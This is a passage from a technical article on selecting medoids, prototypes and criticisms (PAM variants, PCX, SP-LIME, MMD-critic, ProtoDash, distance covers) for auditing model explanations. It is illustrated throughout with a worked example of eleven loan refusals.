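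These guarantees are less reassuring for attribution shares, which must lie between 0 and 1, so no error can move them arbitrarily far. It matters more whether the representative comes from the right part of the group. Suppose the postcode share of loan 6 were 0.80 instead of 0.20. The mean of the eleven loans would rise only from 0.46 to 0.52, but the medoid would jump from 0.20 to 0.80, and the reviewer would read a postcode-driven refusal instead of a debt-driven one. The medoid comes from the majority, so when a group is almost evenly divided, a single case can determine which side it comes from.

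### Finding medoids among many cases

A program can compute a mean in one pass through the cases, but the simplest way to find a medoid is to measure the distance between every pair. For 10,000 refusals, that is about 50 million distances. This is manageable when each distance compares a few numbers, but it can be slow for images or long documents.

Newling and Fleuret (2016), in *A Sub-Quadratic Exact Medoid Algorithm*, reduce the work by ruling out candidates early. For example, loan 6 has a total distance of 3.90, and loan 11 is 0.75 away from it. For any third loan, the distances to loans 6 and 11 must add up to at least 0.75. Summed over all eleven loans, the total for loan 11 must be at least 11 × 0.75 − 3.90 = 4.35. That is more than 3.90, so the program can discard loan 11 without measuring its other distances. (Its true total is 5.35.) Under mild assumptions, the number of distances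 measured grows roughly as n to the power 1.5 instead of n². The saving disappears when the data have very many dimensions, and the shortcut is valid only if the distance is a metric.

K-medoids clustering extends this problem to several groups at once, by looking for the k real cases that minimise the total distance from every case to its nearest medoid. No known method can solve every large instance exactly in a reasonable time, so programs use approximations. The best-known is PAM (Partitioning Around Medoids), which works in two phases:

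1. It adds medoids one at a time, choosing whichever case reduces the total distance most.
2. It considers every swap of a medoid for another case, makes the best one, and repeats until no swap helps.

Each round of swaps in PAM takes on the order of kn² operations. *Faster k-Medoids Clustering* (2018) introduced FastPAM1, which makes exactly the same swaps but is typically about k times faster, because it calculates the effect of removing each of the k medoids in a single pass. A later version, FasterPAM, starts from random medoids and makes each helpful swap as soon as it finds it. *BanditPAM++* (2023) belongs to a family of methods that estimate the value of each swap from a sample of distances, and sample more distances for the promising swaps.

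OneBatchPAM (de Mathelin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2025) draws one random batch of cases and uses it to evaluate every swap, but any case in the full dataset can still become a medoid. The paper compares several methods on five datasets of about 4,000 to 20,000 cases, choosing 10, 50 or 100 medoids.

| Method | Running time relative to FasterPAM | Extra distance from cases to their medoids |
|---|---|---|
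| FasterPAM | 100% | 0% |
| OneBatchPAM, best version | 16% | 1.7% |
| BanditPAM++, two swaps | 1,670% | 2.8% |
| FasterCLARA, which runs FasterPAM on five small samples | 3% | 13% |
| Alternating between groups and medoids | 161% | 20% |
| Random choice | Close to 0% | 63% |

Ibrahim and colleagues adapted the alternating method for their attribution groups. In these tests, the alternating method was slower than FasterPAM and left cases 20% further from their medoids. The tests used a different distance and data other than attributions, so the gap may differ for explanations. Still, anyone who uses the alternating method could run FasterPAM on the same distances to see whether the medoids improve. Neither FasterPAM nor BanditPAM++ finished in a reasonable time on collections of more than roughly 50,000 cases.

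De Mathelin and colleagues warn that OneBatchPAM can miss a small set of cases far from all the others, because the batch may contain none of them. With 100,000 refusals and ten medoids, their formula gives a batch of about 1,380. If 20 of those refusals come from a rare shortcut, the batch has about a 76% chance of missing all 20. The program would then have no measurements showing that those refusals need their own medoid. This is a serious weakness for auditing, where the rare cases may be the ones that matter.

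### Prototypical concept-based explanations

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method for image classifiers that picks the real case nearest a mean. PCX describes each prediction as a vector of the concepts the network used, such as feathers or water, rather than by pixels. Each concept has the same place in the vector wherever it appears in the image, which avoids the main difficulty with comparing heatmaps cell by cell.

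1. The program runs the network on the training images of one class and selects one of the network's internal layers.
2. For each image, it uses LRP to trace the output for that class back to the layer, and adds up the relevance of each neuron across the image. The researchers treat each neuron as one concept, so this gives a concept relevance vector with one number per concept.
3. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of the class. This describes them as several overlapping clouds, or components, each with its own centre and spread.
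4. It takes the centre of each component as a prototype.
5. It shows the reviewer the training image whose vector is closest to that centre. The centre itself, like any centroid, may match no image.

For a vector ν, the mixture in the third step is

p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, S₁) + … + λ_K N(ν; μ_K, S_K)

where K is the number of components, λᵢ is the weight of component i, μᵢ is its centre, and Sᵢ records how much each concept varies and which concepts vary together. N is the bell-shaped normal distribution. If the debt-driven loans formed one component, its centre would be at a postcode share of 0.12, and the reviewer would see one of the loans at 0.10.

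The program can also compare a new prediction with the prototypes by finding the most likely component and subtracting its centre from the new vector. For one flamingo photograph, the difference showed that the network relied more on water and less on red than usual. If the new vector is unlikely under every component of the class, the program can flag the prediction as an outlier. The prototypes also revealed faults in the training data, including tigers labelled "tiger cat" and a watermark that the network associated with cartons.

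Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevances work better than activations, which measure how strongly a neuron responds to an image whether or not the response affects the prediction. In each trial they took eight classes from one animal family, such as eight kinds of snake, and computed one prototype for each. Their coverage score was the percentage of held-out predictions that the program matched to the right class's prototype. Random guessing would score 12.5%. Relevances scored 56.4% on VGG-16, 66.5% on ResNet-18 and 71.3% on EfficientNet-B0, while average activations scored 24.8%, 41.6% and 36.1%. The standard errors were at most 0.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gaps.

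Some of the advantage is expected because LRP starts from the output for a particular class, so a relevance vector, unlike an activation vector, already contains information about that class. The test also used known classes as the groups to recover, but a reviewer wants prototypes that separate different reasons within one class, where there are no labels to check against.

Average activations were more stable than relevances for two of the three networks, scoring 98.7 against 91.7 and 98.8 against 90.6, but less stable for the third, scoring 92.8 against 96.1. To measure stability, the researchers fitted five prototypes to different subsets of the data, matched them up and calculated how similar they were. A stable prototype isn't necessarily informative, since one that looks much the same for every class would also be stable.

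Adding prototypes to a class improved coverage and outlier detection but reduced stability. With more prototypes, a new prediction is more likely to have a close match. But each prototype is based on fewer images, so a slightly different training set can change it. This is awkward for a reviewer, because the extra prototypes that reveal finer distinctions are also the most likely to change if someone repeats the analysis. The researchers leave open how many prototypes to use.

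Dreyer and colleagues also compared the Gaussian mixture with k-means. K-means scored 55.7, 62.8 and 66.9 for coverage, so the mixture's gain ranged from 0.7 to 4.4 points. The mixture needs more data because it estimates how every pair of concepts varies together. For a layer with 512 neurons, that is 131,328 numbers per component, and they acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few images. K-means may be the safer choice for a small class.

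### Central or highest-scoring representatives

In *Framework for Grouping Local Process Models*, Peeva and van der Aalst (2026) compared a central representative with a high-scoring one. They studied local process models rather than classifiers. A local process model is a small diagram of steps that recur in an organisation's records, such as creating a loan offer and then sending it. Software can find hundreds of these patterns in one set of records, many of them nearly identical.

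The researchers used six sets of records, each with 292 to 626 patterns. They grouped similar patterns and picked one from each group, either the most frequent pattern or the medoid. They also picked the most frequent patterns overall, ignoring the groups. They measured coverage as the number of recorded events the chosen patterns accounted for, divided by the number the full set accounted for. They measured diversity as the average distance between the chosen patterns.

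The most frequent pattern in each group usually gave better coverage than the medoid, which is unsurprising because frequent patterns tend to account for many events. The most frequent patterns were also more diverse, although the researchers had expected the medoids to be. They suggest that this is because a medoid balances its distance to every member of its group, including members that resemble patterns in other groups, so the medoids of different groups can end up close together. Similarly, loan 6 became the medoid of all eleven loans because it was closest to the other side.

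Most silhouette scores in this study were between −0.5 and 0.5, which indicates that the groups overlapped. Medoids might do better in well-separated groups. The researchers found at most a weak correlation between the silhouette scores and the quality of the representatives, but they had too few well-separated groupings to be sure. The frequency rule has no exact equivalent for loan refusals, because a pattern can occur hundreds of times in the records while each refusal occurs once. The closest substitute is probably the densest-region rule, which favours refusals with many near-duplicates.

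Representatives of either kind were usually more diverse than the most frequent patterns overall. In the records of one employee who handled loan applications, the three most frequent patterns were variations on selecting, creating and sending an offer, and they covered 372 events. The three most frequent group representatives covered 578 events, the same number as the 20 most frequent patterns covered without grouping.

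## Picking several cases to cover a group or a whole model

If a reviewer has time for only two of the eleven refusals and reads two of the tied debt-driven medoids, the second file will repeat the reasons in the first. It makes more sense to score a set of cases as a whole, but there are usually too many sets to try them all. For example, there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten cases from a lender's 10,000 refusals. Most methods therefore select greedily, starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding the case that raises the score most. Choosing ten cases this way takes about 100,000 evaluations of the score.

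### Why greedy selection works

Suppose the score of a set is the number of loans whose postcode share is within 0.10 of some loan in the set. Loan 2 alone scores 6, because it covers all six debt-driven loans. Loan 3 alone also scores 6, but it adds nothing to a set that already contains loan 2. A score has diminishing returns, or is submodular, if a case never adds more to a larger set than it would to a smaller set inside it. For a score f, any sets S ⊆ T and any case x outside T,

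f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T).

Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, prove that counts of covered items have this property and are also normalised (the empty set scores zero) and monotone (adding a case never lowers the score).

If a score has all three properties, greedy selection of k cases always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score that any k cases could reach. The proof is short:

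1. Let B be the score of the best set of k cases, and let fᵢ be the greedy score after i picks. Adding the whole of the best set to the greedy set would raise the score to at least B, because the score is monotone.
2. Because of diminishing returns, those k cases can't add more together than the sum of what each would add alone. At least one of them would therefore add (B − fᵢ)/k or more.
3. The greedy rule takes the case that adds most, so it gains at least that much. Each pick therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the previous shortfall.
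4. The shortfall starts at B, because the score is normalised. After k picks it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏB, which is always less than B/e.

The guarantee is a little better for small budgets, at 75% for two picks and 65% for ten. Greedy selection can do almost as badly as these guarantees allow. Suppose file A covers 50 of 100 refusals, file B covers the other 50, and file C covers 26 from A's half and 25 from B's. The greedy rule picks C first because it covers 51, then B, which adds 25, for a total of 76. A and B together would have covered all 100.

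*Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) notes that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e in general, unless P = NP. The guarantee improves when the cases overlap little. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the improved guarantee as (1 − e^(−κ))/κ, where κ, the curvature, is 0 if cases never overlap and 1 if some case adds nothing once all the others are in the set. At κ = 0.5 the guarantee is 79%. This is unlikely to help a lender, because a single pair of duplicate refusals makes κ equal to 1 for a coverage count.

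In practice, greedy selection often does much better than its guarantee. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) compared it with the true optimum on four datasets, choosing 5 explanations from 100. Greedy selection averaged 97% to 99% of the best possible coverage. So the more serious risk is probably using a score that doesn't measure what the reviewer needs.

### Covering features: SP-LIME

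Ribeiro and colleagues pair LIME with SP-LIME (SP for "submodular pick"), a method for choosing cases to cover a whole model. The goal is to show the reviewer every important feature at least once.

1. LIME explains every case. Let Wᵢⱼ be the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of case i, ignoring its sign.
2. The program gives each feature an overall importance, Iⱼ = √(Σ Wᵢⱼ), summed over every case i.
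3. It defines the coverage of a set V as

 c(V) = Σ Iⱼ, summed over every feature j for which Wᵢⱼ > 0 in at least one case i in V.

4. It adds cases greedily until it reaches the budget.

This formula for importance is for text. Images need a different measure, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave its details to future work.

The result depends heavily on how many features each explanation lists. In the eleven loans, the debt shares add up to 5.90 and the postcode shares to 5.10. Each feature's importance is the square root of its total, 2.43 for debt and 2.26 for postcode, so full coverage is 4.69. If every explanation lists both features, any single loan gives full coverage and a second adds nothing. All eleven loans then tie for first pick, and the reviewer might see only loan 1, where postcode has 5% of the attribution.

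If each explanation lists only its top feature, the importances become 2.30 for debt and 2.10 for postcode. SP-LIME then picks a debt-driven loan followed by a postcode-driven one, which is what the reviewer needs. But loans of the same kind still tie, so a program that breaks ties by taking the earliest loan in the table would choose loans 1 and 7. Loan 7 is the least typical of the postcode-driven loans.

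This happens because coverage depends only on whether a feature's weight exceeds zero, so a weight of 0.05 counts as much as one of 0.95. The weights also lack signs, so an applicant whose postcode helped would "cover" postcode for everyone else, including those whose postcode hurt them.

SP-LIME did well in a test with simulated users, in which these weaknesses mattered less because each explanation listed at most ten words from product reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten misleading features to the data, then trained pairs of models with nearly equal validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five percentage points apart. The simulated user distrusted any misleading feature that appeared in the chosen explanations, and preferred the model with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME identified the better model more often than random choice of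 cases did, especially when the user saw only a few. The simulated user recognised every misleading feature on sight, though, so the test measured whether the cases revealed the features and not whether a person would notice them. (The researchers also tested people, who did better with SP-LIME's cases than with random ones.)

### Matching the distribution: MMD-critic

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) introduced MMD-critic, which chooses prototypes that together resemble the whole dataset, then adds criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent poorly. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two samples differ. The method needs a similarity function k(x, y) to compare any two cases. This function usually equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become less alike.

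Jitkrittum (2017), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of slides on the method, writes the score of a set S of m prototypes from n cases as

J(S) = (2/nm) Σ k(x, s) − (1/m²) Σ k(s, t)

where the left-hand sum is over every case x and every prototype s, and the right-hand sum is over every pair of prototypes s and t, including each prototype with itself. The left-hand term rewards prototypes that are close to many cases. The right-hand term penalises prototypes that are close to one another. Maximising J is the same as minimising the squared MMD between the prototypes and the full dataset.

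To apply this to the loans, let the similarity be 1 between two loans refused mainly for the same reason and 0 otherwise.

| Loans in the set | Closeness to the data | Redundancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One debt-driven | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Two debt-driven | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| One postcode-driven | 0.91 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two debt-driven, one postcode-driven | 1.03 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

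Adding a second debt-driven loan doesn't raise the score, but adding a postcode-driven loan raises it to 0.50. The highest possible score is 0.504, which requires the prototypes to have the same mix as the data, six debt-driven loans for every five postcode-driven ones. An even split is close to that mix. Adding a third loan lowers the score because it makes the split two to one, which is further from the mix in the data.

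The example also shows that the 63% guarantee does not always apply to MMD-critic. The score is not monotone, since it can fall when a loan joins the set. It also lacks diminishing returns, since a postcode-driven loan scores −0.09 alone but adds 0.41 after a debt-driven one. Jitkrittum lists conditions under which the guarantee holds. One is that the similarity between any two different cases is at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a case's similarity to itself. This limit is 1/1,548 for n = 11 loans and about one in a trillion for 10,000.

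A sufficiently narrow similarity function can meet this condition if all the cases differ, but it then treats nearly all of them as having nothing in common, which defeats the purpose of looking for typical ones. No function of the shares alone can meet it for the loans, because loans 2, 3 and 4 are identical. Even without the guarantee, greedy selection finds the best pair of loans. In an experiment on handwritten digits that Jitkrittum reproduces, Kim and colleagues classified each new image by its nearest prototype. MMD-critic's prototypes gave error rates similar to or lower than those of K-medoids, and its advantage was clearest for the first few prototypes.

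### Adding weights: ProtoDash

MMD-critic gives every prototype equal weight, so it can show that a pattern is common only by choosing several similar cases, which uses up the reviewer's budget. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, instead attach a weight of zero or more to each prototype. For a set S with weights w, the score is the largest value of

Σ wₛμₛ − ½ Σ wₛwₜ k(s, t)

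that any such weights can produce, where μₛ is the average similarity of prototype s to all the cases. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It computes μ for every candidate.
2. It computes each candidate's gap, μⱼ − Σ wₛ k(s, j), summed over the prototypes already in the set. The gap is large when a candidate resembles many cases that the current prototypes don't yet account for.
3. It adds the candidate with the largest gap and recalculates all the weights.
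4. It repeats the second and third steps until it reaches the budget, or until the score barely improves.

With the same 1-or-0 similarity, a debt-driven loan has μ = 6/11 and a postcode-driven loan has μ = 5/11. ProtoDash picks a debt-driven loan first and gives it a weight of 6/11. The gap drops to zero for the other debt-driven loans but stays at 5/11 for the postcode-driven loans, so ProtoDash picks one of those next. The final weights, 6/11 and 5/11, match the proportions of the two kinds of loan, and every remaining gap is zero. A reviewer who reads these two files also learns roughly how many refusals each represents.

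The weights are exact proportions only because the example treats loans of the same kind as interchangeable. If the similarity between different loans of the same kind were 0.8, the two weights would fall to 0.45 and 0.38. The weights need not add up to 1, and Gurumoorthy and colleagues leave adding that constraint to future work. A reviewer should treat the weights as a guide to how common each pattern is, and count the cases separately if exact numbers matter.

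Free weights also remove MMD-critic's restriction on similarities, but the score no longer has full diminishing returns. Gurumoorthy and colleagues show that it is weakly submodular, to a degree measured by the submodularity ratio γ. This ratio compares the total of what several cases each add on their own with what they add together. For a submodular score, the separate gains always total at least as much as the joint gain, so γ is at least 1. If the separate gains could total as little as half the joint gain, γ would be 0.5.

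The guarantee for ordinary greedy selection then becomes 1 − e^(−γ), or 39% when γ is 0.5. ProtoDash has a weaker guarantee because it ranks candidates by their gaps instead of calculating the new score for each one. In experiments, the two were almost equal in quality, and ProtoDash was more than three times as fast on a large retail dataset.

ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. In one experiment, it and K-medoids each chose 200 handwritten digits from a mixed collection of 1,500 to match test sets in which a single digit was increasingly common. When the test set contained only one digit, ProtoDash chose almost only that digit, while K-medoids kept choosing the same mixture. K-medoids was slightly better when all the digits were equally common. A lender might use ProtoDash to find which of last year's fully reviewed refusals best match this month's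 refusals.

### Covering every case within a radius

A distance cover requires each case to lie within a set distance ε of a chosen case, called its exemplar. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, developed a version for data with known classes. They want the prototypes of a class to cover as many of its members as possible, to cover few members of other classes, and to be few in number. They minimise

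(cases left uncovered) + (times a prototype covers a case of another class) + λ × (number of prototypes).

They usually set λ to 1/n, so that the number of prototypes matters only as a tie-breaker. Their greedy version adds whichever case has the highest value of

(new cases of its class covered) − (cases of other classes covered) − λ

and stops when no case has a positive value.

At a radius of 0.10, two exemplars cover all eleven loans. Loan 2, with a postcode share of 0.10, covers loans 1 to 6, for a value of 6 − 1/11 = 5.91. Loan 9, with a share of 0.90, covers the other five. (Loan 5 would do as well as loan 2, and loan 8 as well as loan 9.) Loans 6 and 7 are exactly 0.10 from their exemplars, so this result holds only if the rule includes cases on the boundary. Bien and Tibshirani exclude them, and their rule requires four exemplars at this radius.

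Someone has to choose the radius instead of the number of groups. This choice is easy for the loans. They need four exemplars at a radius of 0.05, but two are enough at any radius from 0.10 up to 0.75, where either loan 6 or loan 7 can cover all of them alone. The wide range over which two exemplars are enough suggests that there are two groups.

Seldon's *ProtoSelect*, which implements Bien and Tibshirani's method in software, can choose the radius automatically. It picks the radius that gives the most accurate predictions when each case is assigned the label of its nearest prototype. This may be a poor choice for a reviewer, who needs a radius that separates cases the model decided for different reasons, even if they have the same label.

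Bien and Tibshirani tried their method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. Zeros and ones were about equally common, but many more of the first 88 prototypes were zeros, because people write zeros in more varied ways. So a pattern with many prototypes may be varied rather than common. The method also avoided sevens that looked too much like ones, because they would have covered images from the wrong class. In a loan review, the same rule would tend to avoid refusals that closely resemble approved applications. Those borderline refusals may be the ones a reviewer most needs to see. A lender can avoid this problem by running the method on the refusals alone, since the penalty for covering other classes is then zero.

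Davidson, Livanos and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Clustering via Exemplars*, form clusters and choose their exemplars at the same time. They prove that finding the smallest set of exemplars is NP-hard even for a single cluster of points on a flat surface, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset. Their greedy algorithm for covering every case may choose more exemplars than the minimum, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of cases.

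Complete coverage can require many exemplars, because each isolated case needs its own. Davidson and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm that limits the number of exemplars and covers at least 63% as many cases as the best set of that size. It can list the cases it leaves uncovered, which the researchers suggest may be anomalies. The list is useful for review because it identifies the decisions that none of the chosen exemplars represents.

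### Covering cases with explanations

ExplainReduce, a method by Seppäläinen and colleagues, tests coverage differently. Many local explanations are small models that can also make predictions for other cases. For example, LIME explains one refusal with a linear formula for the risk score. ExplainReduce counts a case as covered if at least one of the chosen formulas predicts the original model's output for it to within an error ε. It then assigns each case to the formula with the smallest error, so a reviewer can see how many decisions each formula accounts for.

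The researchers' preferred score gives equal weight to coverage and to reducing the average error. It keeps the 63% guarantee because a weighted sum of submodular scores is also submodular if no weight is negative. On many of their twelve datasets, about five explanations predicted the model's outputs as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better.

ExplainReduce also matched or beat SP-LIME on prediction error and on ExplainReduce's own measure of coverage, as expected, because it optimises both and SP-LIME optimises neither. A small prediction error is useful evidence that an explanation applies to another case, but a formula can predict the right score for the wrong reason. For example, a formula based on debt might be accurate for an applicant whom the model refused because of their postcode, if that applicant also had high debt. On a census dataset, a single linear formula for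 the whole model covered about 60% of cases. The reviewer should therefore also compare the two cases' attributions.

### Adding feature importance to the distance

Two recent papers add feature importance to the K-medoids objective, to encourage prototypes that depend on different features. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *This part looks alike this*, choose a set of prototypes P for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They minimise

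Σ min [d(x, p) + β × fi(x, p)]

where the sum is over every case x and the minimum is over every prototype p in P. The distance d depends on how often the trees send two cases to the same endpoint. To compute fi, they square each feature's attribution, divide by the total of the squares for that case, and multiply the results for x and p feature by feature before adding them up. It is close to 1 if the same feature dominates both cases and close to 0 if different features do. The setting β controls how much this matters.

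Because the formula penalizes shared importance, a large β can match a case to a prototype with different reasons. If d is the difference in postcode share, the distance between loans 3 and 9 is 0.80. The value of fi is 0.98 for loan 3 compared with itself and 0.02 for loan 3 compared with loan 9. Once β exceeds about 0.84, the formula matches loan 3 to loan 9 rather than to itself. The resulting set of prototypes is still varied, but anyone who used these matches to extend a verdict would apply it to the wrong loans. *Alike Parts*, the 2026 extension of this work, avoids the problem in its tests by matching new cases to prototypes on tree distance alone.

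Those tests measured how often the nearest prototype's label agreed with the random forest's prediction, across six datasets and three selection algorithms. With SHAP values as the measure of importance, the extra term raised agreement in 7 of the 18 combinations, lowered it in 8 and made no difference in 3. The largest fall was from 0.79 to 0.61. The paper reports a trend towards improvement (p ≈ 0.068), but the settings were chosen to maximise agreement on the test data, which favours the version with more settings to adjust.

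The prototypes seem to draw on a wider range of features. In one diabetes example, a patient and the nearest prototype shared only glucose as an important feature under the original objective, but shared glucose, age and family history under the new one. It is unknown whether this helps people understand a model, and *Alike Parts* leaves user studies to future work.

### Features, cases or the distribution

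These methods are all meant to provide coverage, but they behave very differently when one reason is rare. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 loans, 9,900 because of debt and 100 because of postcode, and loans refused for the same reason are interchangeable.

| Method | What it covers | When a postcode-driven loan first appears | What shows that the reason is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-LIME, listing only the top feature | Features | Second pick | Nothing |
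| MMD-critic | The distribution | 50th or 51st pick | Its small share of the prototypes |
| ProtoDash | The distribution | Second pick | Its weight of 0.01 |
| Greedy distance cover, radius 0.10 | Cases | Second pick | Nothing, unless someone counts the cases covered |

MMD-critic selects the postcode-driven loan late because a set with one loan of each kind would make postcode appear to drive 50% of refusals instead of 1%. Fifty debt-driven loans represent the distribution more accurately, but a reviewer who sees only ten loans would never learn that the model refuses some applicants because of their postcode.

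ProtoDash does better here, but less reliably than the table suggests. If the similarity between different loans of the same kind were 0.8 instead of 1, ProtoDash would pick 25 debt-driven loans before the first postcode-driven one, because small differences among the many debt-driven loans would outweigh the whole postcode group. Even at a similarity of 1, adding the postcode-driven loan raises the score by only 0.00005, so a rule that stops when the score barely improves could leave it out.

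A reviewer who is looking for unacceptable reasons would therefore do better with a method that covers features or cases. A reviewer who wants to describe the lender's decisions as a whole needs to know how common each reason is, which ProtoDash's weights or ExplainReduce's assignments show. ProtoSelect shows this by drawing an image larger if it is the nearest prototype for more cases. The size grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so a prototype for 1,000 cases is only three times as large as one for ten.

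With any of these methods, a program can assign each refusal to its most similar representative and print the count beside that representative's file. The count is informative only if the representatives cover the refusals well. If SP-LIME worked from explanations that listed both features and stopped after one loan, the program would assign all 10,000 refusals to that loan. Printing the largest distance between a representative and its assigned cases would reveal the problem.

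## When one case hides the variety in its group

Suppose a lender treats all eleven refusals as one group and a reviewer reads only the medoid, loan 6. Debt accounts for 80% of the attribution in that file, so the reviewer approves the refusal and the lender extends the approval to the other ten. Five of those, loans 7 to 11, rest mainly on postcode, the reason the reviewer had doubts about. The program applied the medoid rule correctly and the reviewer read the file carefully, but the group was too varied for one case to represent it.

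Groups can be too varied in several ways, and a check that catches one often misses another.

### Two patterns in one group

The distances that the program used to find the medoid can also reveal variety in the group. Loan 6 has a total distance of 3.90 to the other loans. If the program splits the group in two and gives each part its own medoid, the total falls to 0.40, a drop of 90%. The lender could have printed that figure beside the file.

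Splitting any varied group in two reduces the total distance from cases to their representatives, so the size of the fall matters. If cases lie evenly along a line, their average distance to the middle one is a quarter of the line's length. Cutting the line in half and using the middle case of each half reduces that to an eighth, a fall of 50%. For cases that follow a single bell curve, the best split gives a fall of about 41%. So on a single scale like the postcode share, only a fall well above half suggests two patterns. With many features, the fall expected without two patterns is usually smaller, because a split along one feature leaves the variation in the others untouched.

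When one case hides the variety in its group, the obvious remedy is to show two. *CROCS* (Yerbury, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about electricity customers, whom energy companies usually group by daily consumption and summarise with one typical day per group. It compares a group that follows one pattern on 90% of days with a group that alternates between two patterns, one on 45% of days and the other on 40%. Both groups are consistent, but one typical day describes the second group badly.

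A study of 300 Australian households with solar panels, using data from 60 summer workdays, found some groups with one dominant daily pattern and others with more varied patterns. In one group, consumption peaked at or just after midnight on 90% of days. In another, the panels produced very little relative to consumption on 40% of days and a moderate amount on 35%.

Their method produces several typical days for each group:

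1. A program clusters each household's days and keeps the medoid of each cluster, along with the number of days it represents.
2. It compares two households by matching each typical day in one with the most similar typical day in the other. Common days count for more in the average.
3. It groups the households using that distance.
4. Within each group, it links the typical days that matched and looks for densely linked sets. Each set gets its own profile.

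Every profile comes with the percentage of households and the percentage of days it covers.

Yerbury and colleagues also tested the effect of choosing the wrong number of clusters in the first step. On simulated households, too few clusters made it harder to recover the true groups, but extra clusters did almost no harm. Even when about half the days were outliers, using twice the true number gave acceptable results. Model decisions may differ, since an extra cluster in that test only added computing time, whereas an extra group of refusals gives a reviewer another file to read. I still expect too many groups to be the safer mistake in a review, because a reviewer can treat two similar files as one but can't know that loan 9 exists after reading only loan 6.

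### A small subgroup far from the centre

The split test can fail when one pattern is rare. Suppose a group contains 100 copies of each of the six debt-driven loans, plus six refusals with a postcode share of 0.90. The medoid has a postcode share of 0.10, and the total distance to it is 24.8. The best split in two reduces this to 14.2. That is a fall of 43%, about the same as for a bell curve with no separate pattern in it.

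That split divides the debt-driven refusals and leaves the six postcode-driven ones in a group whose medoid has a postcode share of 0.20. The same happens with three or four medoids. The six get their own medoid only when there are five, and by then every distinct share in the data has one. This is because K-medoids minimises the total distance from all cases to their medoids. Six refusals at a distance of 0.70 add 4.2 to the total, while a hundred at a distance of 0.05 add 5.

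Something similar happened with the "carton" class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Dreyer and colleagues applied PCX, their method for finding prototypes among the concepts a network uses, to a network trained on ImageNet. The class had two faults, which were found in different ways.

The first was visible in the prototype itself, whose most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark covering the whole image. The watermark is faint, so a reviewer who saw only the photograph might well have noticed only a carton. PCX also shows the concepts that contributed most to the prediction, with other images that illustrate each one, and this made the watermark hard to miss.

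The prototype did not show the second fault, which was that the network used cats' features as evidence for "carton". Dreyer and colleagues found it by looking at the training images that differed most from the prototype, which included a cluster of cats sitting in cartons. The network gave these images a high probability of being cartons, so a search for uncertain predictions would probably have missed them. When the researchers allowed eight prototypes for the class, one of them represented the cats.

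Adding prototypes also changed how other classes appeared. A single prototype for "fireboat" showed boats spraying water, while more prototypes showed that the network distinguished these from boats that weren't spraying. A reviewer who saw only the first prototype could reasonably have concluded that the network needed water jets to recognise a fireboat.

Adding prototypes until every rare pattern has one would soon give a reviewer more cases than they have time to read. A quicker precaution is to print the largest distance from the medoid to any case in its group beside the medoid's file, as with sets of representatives. For the 606 refusals, the largest distance is 0.80, although 99% of them are within 0.10 of the medoid. A large distance can come from a rare pattern or a single data error, so the reviewer has to open the farthest file to find out which.

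### A wide spread

Some groups have no separate patterns but still vary too much for one case to represent them. For example, postcode's share of the explanation might be 0 in the first of eleven refusals, 0.10 in the second, and so on up to 1. A reviewer who accepts the medoid, where the share is 0.50, has not judged a refusal that rests entirely on postcode. Splitting the group doesn't solve this, because the shares are evenly spaced and there is no natural place to divide them. The neural network whose explanations ran continuously from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease would pose the same problem.

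The table compares this group with the earlier ones. The last column shows how much the total distance falls after the best split into two.

| Group | Average distance to the medoid | Largest distance | Members within 0.10 | Fall after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans 1 to 6 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 100% | 50% |
| All eleven loans | 0.35 | 0.75 | 45% | 90% |
| 600 debt-driven and 6 postcode-driven refusals | 0.04 | 0.80 | 99% | 43% |
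| Eleven evenly spaced refusals | 0.27 | 0.50 | 27% | 50% |

No single column fully describes the variety in a group. The average distance makes the third group look almost as uniform as the first, and the fall after splitting makes the fourth look exactly like the first. A lender that reports only one measure of spread should probably choose the largest distance, which is small only for the first group. The other measures help show what kind of problem a group has.

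For a wide group, the reviewer could read a series of cases instead of one typical case. For example, they could read cases with postcode shares of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and say at what share the reasons stop being acceptable. The lender can then apply the reviewer's approval to the refusals below that share and send the rest for individual review.

### Criticisms

MMD-critic adds criticisms, the cases its prototypes describe badly, because Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex dataset. It looks for them with a witness function, which Jitkrittum writes as

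f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, y) − (1/m) Σ k(x, s)

where the left-hand sum is over all n cases y, the right-hand sum is over the m prototypes s, and k is the same similarity function as before. The first term is high if the dataset has many cases like x, and the second is high if many of the prototypes are like x. A positive value therefore means that cases like x are more common than the prototypes suggest. A negative value means that the prototypes exaggerate how common they are. MMD-critic ignores the sign and looks for values far from zero in either direction.

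For example, suppose the similarity between two of the 606 refusals is 1 when their postcode shares are equal and falls steadily as the shares move apart, reaching 0 when they differ by 0.20 or more. If MMD-critic can choose only one prototype, it chooses a refusal with a share of 0.10.

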